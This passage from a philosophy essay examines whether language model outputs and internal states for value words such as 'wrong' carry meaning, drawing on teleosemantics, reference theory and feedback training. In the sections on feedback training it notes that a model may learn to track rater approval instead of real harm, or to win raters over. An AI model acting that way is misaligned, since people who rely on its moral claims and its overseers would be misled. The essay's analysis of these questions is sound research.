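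If descent from human usage were enough to give a word meaning, a parrot's squawk of "wrong" would have meaning too, since the parrot also got the word from people. Grindrod sets a stricter condition, that the word's function must help explain why it appears on this occasion. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one picks up very little of what made people choose their words. A large model picks up far more, including the topic, the grammar and the direction of the argument, so the uses that have kept "wrong" in English help explain why the model writes it after "Cruelty to animals is". Grindrod concedes that this explanation involves a massive analysis of past usage, which isn't how it works in people. The condition also seems to be a matter of degree, and he doesn't say how much a system must pick up to meet it.

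### Chains, designers and copies

Other philosophers agree that a model's words have meaning but disagree about where it comes from. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, starts from Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone far along the chain can refer to Barack Obama even if all she has heard about him is the false claim that he was born abroad. Kripke adds that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, so someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't continue the old chain.

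Koch assumes that models have no intentions. He argues that speakers are required to intend to use a word as others have used it because this keeps new uses in line with old ones. People need that intention because they are free to depart from past usage. A model's design also keeps its usage consistent, because developers build it to apply words as its training texts do. Koch adds that even people need the intention only when they first learn a name. After that, they keep referring to the same person or thing unless they decide to use the name differently.

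In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) considers this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models learn words differently from people and can't do everything with them that people can, such as warn or apologise. Koch responds in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a person who somehow couldn't warn or apologise could still refer to people by name. Green proposes instead that words carry their standard meaning whenever a system produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Koch replies that if he made up the name "Buguhajorishka", he wouldn't be referring to a stranger who happened to have it, however good his grammar was.

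Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join these chains, because training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone counting the occurrences of "and" in a shelf of philosophy books would get the same number whether or not Kant had meant anything by his sentences. Wheeler thinks a model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions. A thermostat intends nothing, but its display can truthfully give the temperature as 70.3°F because somebody designed it to do so. In the same way, the designers of ChatGPT set out to build a system that gives true and relevant answers, and largely succeeded.

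The photocopier is a good test of Wheeler's objection to Koch. It responds only to marks on paper, yet its copy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this example to argue that the low-level mechanism doesn't matter as long as it reliably passes on the right features of the original. They also describe a problem for accounts like Wheeler's. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot to produce meaningful text.

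Designers' intentions are an even less promising source of meaning for value sentences. A thermostat has a clear purpose, but developers might want a model's answer about bullfighting to be correct, inoffensive or balanced. The meaning of "wrong" in that answer shouldn't depend on which of these they wanted.

### New sentences and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares models to libraries and printing presses, "cultural technologies" that pass on what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the combined view "bibliotechnism". If this view is correct, any meaning in a model's text derives from meaningful text that people wrote first.

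A copied sentence could plausibly have derivative meaning, but models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach these through simpler programs. One program draws single words at random from human texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance. Another program takes a whole sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the original sentence's structure.

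They propose that language models preserve a more general feature, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it using the conventions of English. Models that learn from intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. On this account, if a model is given a new design of hen cage and writes "It would be wrong to keep hens in this", the sentence can be meaningful even if no person has ever written it.

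New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Here the named parts are new too, so their names can't have come from the training text.

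Lederman and Mahowald look for other people whose intentions might give these names a reference. The raters in feedback training are one possibility, but they expect that a model without that training could do the task well enough. The user is another, but a random process could produce the same prompt by chance. The last possibility is readers. But if frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from the noise, and it still wouldn't be an English word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand these. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names are meaningless but the rest of a model's text is meaningful.

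Little of this affects the sentence about cruelty, because it contains no new words. The problem would arise if a model coined a value word, perhaps for a kind of mistreatment that had no name. Even then, the model could explain it in existing words, and the explanation would get its meaning from those words in the usual way.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an expression has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that models don't have them.

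To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has said something false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though a different interpretation was more natural to her hearers.

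They then extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to the conventions of English. They think only her intentions and beliefs can do this. These needn't be conscious or elaborate. Sita has the right intention if her thought about a flying mammal leads her to speak.

They support the second premise by describing how models process text. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. For example, "bat" gets the same code whichever sense the writer meant. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.

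The claim about "bat" holds only for the start of the process. Grindrod explains that current models repeatedly adjust the list of numbers representing each word based on the words around it. "Bat" can therefore end up with different numbers in a passage about caves and a passage about cricket. This difference could settle the ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the model intends to talk about mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also reply that the adjusted numbers are open to many interpretations.

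Defenders of inherited meaning need not settle that dispute, because they reject the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's original means, so a machine with no intentions can produce meaningful text if the right kind of process connects it to someone who had them. But they deny that a model is connected in this way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours and write the same strings. They conclude that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for meaning.

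A photocopier would do no better on this test. If Carson had written the same marks in English*, the photocopy would look the same but mean something else. This shows that we can't work out what a text means by examining only the machine that produced it. Koch and Grindrod can accept this because they think the meaning depends on the history of the words, so a model that had learned from English* texts would be writing English*.

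The first premise is more convincing when the surrounding text leaves part of a sentence's meaning open. If a model writes "Malik is quite tall" with no context, there may be no fact about whether "tall" means tall for a five-year-old or tall compared with people in general. But the sentence is still about Malik's height, so a sentence can be indefinite in one respect and still mean something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. They say that readers attribute an "ersatz meaning" to the text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model's answer mentions a bat, it is useful to assume that the word stands for the animal. This pretence works far better with models than it would with ants, and the obvious reason is that a model's words come from people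 who used them with those meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this explanation and still refuse to call the result meaning. The disagreement would then be mostly about the word "meaning", because both sides would expect readers to interpret the text the same way and learn the same things from it.

### What is different about "wrong"

Most of these arguments concern names and descriptive words. Koch extends his account to "paradigm terms" such as "water", "tiger" and "money". People introduce such a term with samples, and it then applies to everything of the same type. The account works only if the samples share a reasonably objective type.

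English speakers agree about most samples of water, but the letter-writer and a bullfighting fan disagree about whether a bullfight is a sample of wrongdoing, and they might still disagree after settling every fact about the bull. A realist who identifies wrongness with some objective type, such as being part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern, can apply Koch's account to "wrong" directly. For an expressivist, there is no property at the end of the chain for "wrong" to refer to.

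Evans's theory has a similar gap, because it is hard to say who would be in direct contact with wrongness and so count as a producer. Grindrod leaves aside meaning that doesn't represent something, and gives expressivist accounts as an example.

Millikan's theory handles value words best because it also gives functions to language that tells people what to do. Grindrod notes that she thinks the function of the imperative mood is to make hearers comply. If "wrong" has stayed in use partly because it leads hearers to avoid and condemn things, then this is one of its functions, and the word keeps it when a model copies it. The theory also allows for disagreement over bullfighting. The letter-writer and the fan use the same word to push people in opposite directions, and they could hardly disagree if they didn't share its meaning.

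The word "wrong" keeps this function even if its producer is unmoved. When a computer at a railway station assembles a warning to stand clear of the doors, passengers have received an instruction, and they can act on it by stepping back, although the computer doesn't care whether anyone gets hurt. Similarly, a reader might cancel a trip to the bullring because a model wrote that bullfighting is wrong, and the word would then have served part of its purpose.

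Sinclair suggests that calling an act wrong also signals a readiness to act against it. If this signal is part of the word's function, then when a model without that readiness writes "wrong", the word still has its function but can't perform it. Similarly, if someone plays a recording of a hen's food call over bare ground, the chicks come running because the call still means that there is food, even though there isn't any. A farmer who reads a model's condemnation of cruelty and concludes that the model will avoid ordering cramped cages could be misled in the same way.

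If people got much of their moral talk from sources that aren't ready to act on it, the meaning of "wrong" might change. People would gain less by treating the word as a sign that the speaker is ready to act, so on Millikan's account that part of its function could fade. The word might still steer people away from harmful behaviour, because the benefits of that depend on whether the behaviour is harmful, not on who wrote the sentence.

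If Harms is right that the meaning of "wrong" depends on the mechanism behind the speaker's feeling, the model's sentence would also have a less definite meaning than the letter-writer's. In a model with no such feeling, nothing determines which possible meaning "wrong" has, so the word is ambiguous in the way "bat" is. The surrounding text will often make the meaning clear, for instance if the model then describes the bull's pain, but "Bullfighting is wrong" on its own might remain ambiguous.

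### Meaning without sincerity

A statement is sincere if the speaker is in the state of mind it expresses, but an insincere statement can still be fully meaningful. A politician who secretly loves bullfights may tell an animal charity that bullfighting is wrong, and his sentence means exactly what it would if a sincere speaker said it. If it didn't, he wouldn't be deceiving anyone. Expressivists, who hold that "wrong" expresses disapproval, can agree, because that connection is part of the language and holds even when a particular speaker doesn't disapprove.

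Koch makes a related distinction between what a name refers to and whom a particular speaker has in mind, and he claims only that the names in a model's text refer. Text can therefore have its ordinary meaning when nobody is using it to express anything, and in that case it is neither sincere nor insincere. The politician is insincere because he has a view about bullfighting and misrepresents it. If a model has no view about bullfighting, it has nothing to misrepresent, so its answer is not a lie. We could call the answer sincere only if we found a matching judgement in the model, and a lie only if we found a conflicting one.

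A base model may write that bullfighting is wrong when it continues an ethics textbook, and that it isn't wrong when it continues a bullring's brochure. Both sentences mean what they would mean if a person had written them, and the model uses "wrong" correctly in each. But using the word correctly doesn't show which of the two sentences, if either, matches an internal state that would affect how the model treated a bull.

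## What do a model's internal representations of value stand for?

The words in a model's output can get their meaning from English, but its internal states don't belong to any language that people have spoken. These states are activation vectors, lists of numbers that the model updates as it processes text. Suppose researchers find a pattern in these numbers that appears whenever a text mentions dogfights, beaten horses or cramped cages, and that makes the word "wrong" more probable. They might label the pattern "harm", but it could instead stand for what people call harm, or for what raters mark as harm. Each of these possible contents is descriptive, and a model could represent any of them without having a state that directs it to prevent harm.

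Researchers look for such patterns with probes, small programs that they train to read a property off the activation vectors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes the success of probes as strong evidence that models carry information about the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) reviews similar findings. In one, the similarities between a model's activation patterns for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" modestly matched the similarities between the colours. In another, activity along one dimension followed the order of events in history.

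Williams warns that matches like these are easy to find. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain wouldn't represent the asteroids. A more worrying explanation of the colour result is that the model captured only how people use colour words. People's use of those words reflects the colours, so the model would match the colours too. A "harm" pattern might likewise match harm only because it matches the way people write about harm. To decide whether the pattern represents harm or the way people write about it, a teleosemanticist asks which match explains why training kept the pattern.

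### What prediction keeps

Take a body of text in which "Cruelty to animals is" continues with "wrong" 90% of the time and "fine" 10% of the time. (Some of that tenth will be villains, jokes and quotations.) If a model gives "wrong" the probability q and "fine" the rest, its expected loss at that position is:

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "wrong" | Expected loss, in nats |
|---|---|
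| 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.470 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 |

(A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q). A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 99.9% does about as badly as one that gives it 50%, because each rare "fine" adds so much to its loss.

Someone who writes a letter condemning bullfighting doesn't call cruelty fine one time in ten. If a model started out with her firmness, it would lose it when pretrained on text in which one writer in ten defends bullfighting. Pretraining produces something more like a pollster who knows that nine in ten townspeople condemn it. If bullrings flooded the web with leaflets until the split was 60 to 40, the model would predict the text best by giving condemnation a probability of 0.6, even though the bulls were treated no differently.

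A model usually sees more text than four words. Suppose nine-tenths of the texts come from writers who call cruelty wrong 99% of the time, and the rest from cockfighting brochures that call it wrong 9% of the time. The overall figure is still 90%. But a model that can tell the two kinds of text apart can predict "wrong" with 99% probability in the first and 9% in the second, which cuts its average loss from 0.325 to about 0.081. Training will therefore favour an internal state that represents who is writing. When such a model continues the letter-writer's letter, it may sound as firm as she does because it has correctly predicted how firm she is.

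Under the output-based schema, a state that raises the probability of "wrong" in this way fairly clearly describes what such writers tend to say. Its consumer is the machinery that turns activation vectors into probabilities, and that machinery has lowered the loss when "wrong" was a likely continuation in texts of that kind. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler system, an algorithm that gives each word its own list of numbers. Mallory argues that the descriptive contents of those lists are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

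A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, so one way to test what a model's states represent is to ask what would count as a mistake. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear the news and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained writes "Warsaw" too. This is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is correct if the task is to predict what people write, and pretraining sets only the prediction task. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, makes the same point about Santa Claus. A model that says Santa exists is wrong by our standards, but by its own it may be predicting the text very well.

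Similarly, if a new way of stunning hens were agonising but hardly anyone knew, pretraining would not correct a model that gave "humane" a high probability after "This method is".

### Whether prediction can reach past the text

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gave the best-known argument that training can give a model's states content about the world. The revised, published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. A state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

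Models meet the causal condition indirectly, because people saw fires and wrote about them, and models learned from what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Grindrod agrees that this kind of indirect link is not unusual, so his doubt about pretraining is about the selection condition.

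Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. They argue that pretraining should favour internal states that track the situations behind the text. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model needs fewer parameters to represent the situation and predict the words from it than to memorise the descriptions.

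Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal patterns that record which squares are "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers altered those patterns to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They conclude that these patterns have the function of tracking the board.

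Othello is an unusually favourable case because a full list of moves fixes the position on the board. The game therefore can't show whether a model's internal state represents the board or summarises the moves. Suffering is different, because hens can suffer without any text recording it. Coelho Mollo and Millière present the argument tentatively and expect it to hold only in limited domains, such as games with strict rules.

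Their argument still works better for harm than for wrongness. In a story where a boy leaves a dog in a hot car, a state that registers the dog's distress would help a model predict the panting, the broken window and the vet's bill, whatever words the writer chose. But once the model has worked out what happened to the dog and who is telling the story, a state that registers whether the act really was wrong would seem to add little to its predictions. If Sinclair is right that moral judgements indicate mutually disadvantageous patterns, tracking those patterns might improve a model's predictions, but only as far as writers' judgements follow them.

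Even the state for distress would have lowered the loss just as well if the story were fiction and no dog had ever been in the car. An actual dog's distress therefore doesn't explain the state's success across the training text. At most, the state represents that a dog is in distress according to the text. People reading a novel have thoughts like this too, but they have usually encountered real dogs.

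### What feedback and checks keep

Training on example answers works like pretraining, so a state survives if it helps to predict what the demonstrator wrote. Feedback training has no text to match, only a score to raise and a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy. Suppose the earlier copy gives "wrong" 90% and "fine" 10%, the reward model scores "wrong" at 1 and "fine" at 0, and the weight β of the penalty is 0.5. The best odds of "wrong" against "fine" are then:

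9 × e^(1/β) = 9 × e² ≈ 66.5

This puts the probability of "wrong" at about 98.5%. Feedback can therefore produce the firmness that prediction removes, but for whichever answer scores higher. If the scores were reversed, the probability of "wrong" would fall to about 55%, or to 0.04% with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1).

For their main argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training a model on these preferences strengthens internal states that help it give accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so they conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the world. A state can still misrepresent the world, as when one that usually helps the model name the right capital leads it to name the wrong one.

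Williams also thinks that training on feedback gives a model a different task from prediction, since human judges choose answers partly for what they mean. The philosopher Patrick Butlin made a related distinction earlier, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argued that language models can't represent objects outside language because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots were more likely to do so, since their tasks may concern the world.

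Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, a fairly marginal procedure, should decide whether a model represents anything, when the base model is already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether it represents anything are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. This seems right, but as they acknowledge, their argument covers only subjects on which the judges care about accuracy. And if a state already existed in the base model and feedback left it alone, feedback isn't why it is there, and its function would still be the one it got from prediction.

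Value statements are also a harder case than statements about capitals. A judge who is unsure of Poland's capital can look it up, but no reference book settles whether bullfighting is wrong, and expressivists deny that there is a moral fact about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that harmlessness, another common standard in feedback training, also concerns the world, because it requires a model to avoid answers that could do damage. But a judge comparing two answers about hen cages can't see what happens to the hens, so she rates the damage she expects.

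Task reinforcement can avoid this dependence on opinion. When a program checks a sum, no judge's beliefs affect the score, as long as the programmer wrote the check correctly. The same would be true of the farm model if its score rises when the hens have fewer injuries. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, point to robots trained on images, bodily states and actions together. Some of the robots' internal states survive because they help bring about particular results in the world. However, the checks in common use cover mathematics and code, which have little to do with cruelty.

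Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a pattern of activity in a model can acquire a function during a conversation. When a prompt contains several worked examples, the model may in effect search for the rule behind them, which would favour some patterns over others. If a user labelled ten farms "cruel" or "acceptable" and asked about an eleventh, the relevant pattern might briefly have the function of tracking whatever the user's labels tracked, which could be the hens' condition or the user's dislike of large farms.

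### Harm or the raters' opinion of it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the claim that models meet the condition about selection. It concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. If so, a model's "cruelty" state would stand for people's belief that something is cruel. The paper adds that a system can be competent at matters concerning the world, at least where understanding is at issue, without having states about the world. A model could then answer questions about animal welfare very well even if its states were only about what people think of animal welfare.

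Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that any implicit beliefs a model had, even after fine-tuning, would be about correlations between tokens. Their view fits training on example answers, but it doesn't fit feedback training well, since a model can earn a high score for a sentence that appears in no data set.

Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, argues that a frog's internal state when it snaps at a black speck represents food, because food explains why the habit of snapping survived. If the specks had stopped being food, the frogs that snapped at them would have starved.

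Feedback training seems to give the opposite result. If raters approved of a harmful answer, training would still strengthen the internal state that produced it. The harm can affect training only through the ratings. By the standard that makes the frog's state about food, the model's state appears to be about approval.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that this is a difference in kind. The frog's own survival depends on the flies that its states track. Raters are connected to the world too, but the model receives only a number from them, so its connection to the world is only through theirs. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what they write.

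A model can fall out of date, as the Mars example shows, but so can a person. Someone who missed the news about Kraków still has a belief about Poland's capital, and the belief is false because it is about Poland. Cojocariu's requirement that a system's own survival be at stake is also stricter than many teleosemanticists would accept. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) counts both natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that create functions.

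A trainer teaching a dog to detect explosives might hide some in one of several suitcases and give the dog a treat when it sits beside the right one. She decides when to give treats based on her belief about where the explosives are, but the dog's state responds to the smell and isn't about her belief. Responding to the smell has earned treats because her belief was correct. Another dog might earn the same treats by learning to watch her face and sit when she looks pleased, and its state would be about the trainer.

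A model could resemble either dog. It might have a state that responds to what a text reveals about the hens, such as their injuries and the space they have, and that led to high scores because raters care about those things. It might instead have a state that responds to signs of what raters like, such as a concerned tone or a mention of animal charities. Feedback selects for approval in both cases, so that fact doesn't settle what either state is about. The comparison slightly overstates the model's contact with the hens, since the dog smells the explosives but the model only reads about the hens.

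We could also consider a longer selection process, in which a company might replace raters it caught approving dangerous advice and withdraw a model whose advice had hurt people. Real harm would then help explain why the surviving models have their internal states. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a similar chain, in which evolution shaped people, people designed the training algorithm and the algorithm shaped the model, but it doesn't treat the chain as a necessary part of a theory of meaning. Harm can matter somewhere along such a chain, but withdrawing a whole model over one dangerous medical answer does little to select the internal state associated with cruelty to hens.

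### Meaning as what training made accurate

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, offers a simpler rule in *Teleosemantics!*: a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. Demski uses the rule to explain why a map is about a territory but the territory isn't about the map. Shared information can't explain this, because each carries as much information about the other. The rule can, because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the territory and not the other way round.

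The rule gives the same answer for pretraining as for the 90/10 example. The algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the text and does not change the text, so the probabilities are about the text. The rule is harder to apply to feedback. Demski distinguishes a speaker who tries to represent something accurately from one who chooses words to make the audience believe something. A model that raters reward may be doing something like either. If its answers score well because they are accurate, training has optimised partly for accuracy. If they score well because they win raters over, its words are no longer like a map, and they may even change the territory by altering what raters think.

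Demski adds that an answer is a better guide when somebody has optimised that particular answer for accuracy than when they have optimised the whole set of possible answers together. Training adjusts one set of parameters to do well on average over millions of texts and ratings, so it can leave an inaccurate answer about hens uncorrected if the parameters that produce it do well enough on other texts and ratings.

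### When several contents fit

More than one description of what a state was selected for may be correct. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of function. The frog's state, for example, helped its ancestors both because it tracked flies and because it tracked food. This creates a problem for theories of content, which Bergman (2024) defines in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*. A theory is semantically indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for each of two or more contents. Those contents make up what Bergman calls the representation's "indeterminacy profile".

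The profile can be quite small. Bergman gives the toy example of a theory on which a thought is about whatever helped to cause it. On that theory, his thought that his mother is tall would be about both her height and the Christmas visit that prompted it, but not about Neil Armstrong. Similarly, a model's state might have harm, talk of harm and ratings of harm in its profile, but not asteroids.

Bergman thinks that teleosemanticists can accept some indeterminacy as a fact about representations, as long as content still does its work. It should allow for error, make sense of the behaviour that a state leads to, and pick out conditions that the state carries information about. For most purposes, a profile containing all three candidates would do this well enough, because harm, talk of harm and ratings of harm usually go together. Some invented cases from a hen farm show where they separate:

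| Case | Does it harm the hens? | Do people call it cruel? | Do raters mark it as cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker beats a hen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new gas causes pain that nobody has noticed | Yes | No | No |
| A harmless leg ring looks painfully tight | No | Yes | Yes |
| A report gives overcrowding only as a technical code | Yes | Yes, if they know the code | No, because they don't know it |

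Staying inactive in the gas case would be a mistake if the state stands for harm, but correct if it stands for either of the others. If all three are in its profile, there may be no fact about whether it has made a mistake. A farmer who relies on the model to protect hens would find that unsatisfactory, because she most needs help with the pain that goes unnoticed.

The true content may not be on this list. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have "alien" contents, because their training rewards different things than human life does. A state researchers label "cruelty" might track something English has no word for, such as a mixture of injury, blame and the kind of story people write about both.

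*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't depend on training history. AI systems are artefacts, so they can get functions from what people design, deploy or use them to do. An internal part then has the function of doing whatever contributes to that use, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures. Similarly, if a farm uses a model to keep hens from injury, and one of the model's internal states helps by registering harm, then that state stands for harm, regardless of what earned the model a high score in training.

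This suits engineers, who mostly want to know why a system fails at the job they have given it. It also means that a state's content can easily change when the model is given a different job. An advertising agency could use the same model to find out which farming practices the public will call cruel, and the same state would then stand for public opinion. The content of the letter-writer's judgement doesn't depend on its being useful to somebody else. A state with a deployment function might therefore represent harm for the farmer's purposes without giving the model anything like the letter-writer's judgement.

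### Evidence that could decide

For a theory that relies on history, the training record is the best place to start. Researchers would look for cases where harm, talk of harm and ratings of harm didn't all occur together, and check which of them the score tracked. If the record contains no such cases, it can't show which of the three the state stands for, and Bergman may be right that the answer is indeterminate. If it contains many, researchers could remove one kind of case at a time, retrain the model and see whether the state still forms.

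Retraining a large model is expensive, but a small model trained on a simulated farm would be enough to test the idea. The simulation would keep a hidden record of each hen's injuries. Narrators would describe the farm but sometimes overlook an injury, and raters would judge the model's advice but tend to overlook different things. The researchers would train one copy of the model on the narrators' text alone, a second on the text and the raters' scores, and a third on the text and scores based on the hidden record. Because they would know exactly what each copy's training had rewarded, they could compare how the copies' internal states behave when the hens' actual injuries differ from what the narrators describe or the raters notice.

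Tests on a finished model are easier to run but harder to interpret. Researchers could describe the gas in neutral terms, reporting the hens' stress hormones and movements but nobody's opinion, and check whether the "harm" state becomes active. If it does, the state isn't just a response to words of condemnation. But a state can respond to things it doesn't have the function of indicating. When a toad snaps at a bead, for example, its internal state still represents food. The result would therefore support the view that the model's state represents harm only if responding to signs of injury had also helped the model during training.

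Shared mistakes would be more revealing. Suppose raters regularly missed overcrowding when a report gave it as a code, even though the pretraining texts explained that code. If the state appeared in response to the code before feedback training and disappeared afterwards, that would be good evidence that feedback had tied it to the raters' judgements. If the state still appeared despite the low scores, the raters' judgements would be a poor explanation for it. Researchers would then need to find out whether the pretraining texts had linked the code to the hens' injuries or only to the word "cruel".

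Even clear evidence that a state represents harm would not show that the model judges harm to be wrong. Shea's theory is about representations simpler than beliefs and desires, such as those that help someone keep their balance while walking. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model could have states about the world without understanding anything. So training could select a state for registering that hens are suffering, without that state being a judgement that their suffering is wrong.

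## Does learning by imitation make a value motivate?

A model could register that hens are suffering and still order the cramped cages if the state that registers their suffering isn't connected to its choices. In people, the two are usually connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), people normally feel moved to do what they judge to be right, and when they change their minds, their motivation changes too. If the letter-writer became convinced that free-range hens suffer as much as caged ones, we would expect her to stop paying extra for free-range eggs. Philosophers disagree about why motivation follows judgement so reliably, and therefore about what a model would have to copy.

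### How judgements move people

Motivational internalists think nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having at least some motivation to do it. Externalists think whether the judgment motivates her depends on something else about her, such as a desire to do what is right. Hardly any internalists claim that the motivation that comes with such a judgment always outweighs other motivations, so both views are compatible with a letter-writer who buys cheap eggs when she is short of money.

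The amoralist is a problem for internalists, because he says sincerely that kicking the dog is wrong but feels no pull to stop. They usually reply that he doesn't understand the word "wrong", or that he uses it in an "inverted commas" sense and means only that other people call the act wrong. A criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may use the word this way when he tells the judge he knows he did wrong. Externalists reply that moral judgements obviously motivate some people much more than others, and that the amoralist is only the extreme case, a person they don't motivate at all.

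Depression is harder for internalists to explain. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a woman who has looked after her ailing uncle for years. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she still believes that she ought to help him but has no motivation to. She still seems to understand "ought", so many internalists make the weaker claim that such a judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational.

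Michael Smith objects that externalists must explain a good person's motivation by a desire to do whatever is right, which would mean she helps a friend only because helping is right. He calls this a fetish, because a good person cares about the friend directly. Externalists answer that she can care about both her friend and doing what is right. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a concern which began as a wish to be moral can later motivate someone without that wish.

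Psychopaths look like real amoralists, and Bromwich (2013) mentions them among the everyday examples that externalists cite. The experimental evidence is less clear. In 1995, James Blair asked psychopathic offenders whether harmful acts, such as hitting someone, would still be wrong if the rules allowed them, and asked the same about breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopaths tended to say that all the acts would still be wrong, perhaps to make a good impression, while other offenders distinguished between the two kinds. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in advance how many of the listed acts people generally consider morally wrong, so that condemning everything would gain them nothing. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the other offenders.

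Someone who can sort the acts knows what other people condemn. An internalist can call this an inverted-commas judgement, meaning a judgement about what others call wrong. An externalist can call it a real moral judgement that doesn't motivate, so the result is compatible with both views. A psychopath's crimes don't settle the question either, because he may have had a weak motive to hold back and a stronger one to go ahead. A language model would probably sort the acts well too, and both views could explain its success in the same way.

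### Why judgement might move people directly

Suikkanen (2023) in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* classifies theories of how normative judgements motivate us by the mechanism they propose. A judgement might contain the motivation, produce it directly, or produce it only with the help of a third state, such as a desire to do what one ought to do. Suikkanen argues that evolution probably gave us the direct mechanism.

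The argument shares a premise with Sinclair's account of moral judgement: judgements about what people ought to do helped our ancestors to co-operate, and could do so only by changing what people were motivated to do. Hunters may agree on who ought to chase the animals and who gets the easier job of releasing the traps, but they will eat only if the agreement motivates them to do their share.

Biologists predict which mechanism evolved by asking which variants were available, how reliable each was and how much energy it used. Some marine bacteria, for instance, need to avoid oxygen. A bacterium could detect oxygen directly or detect depth, since deeper water usually has less oxygen. If it could measure both equally accurately, depth would still be a less reliable guide to where the oxygen is, unless depth and oxygen matched perfectly.

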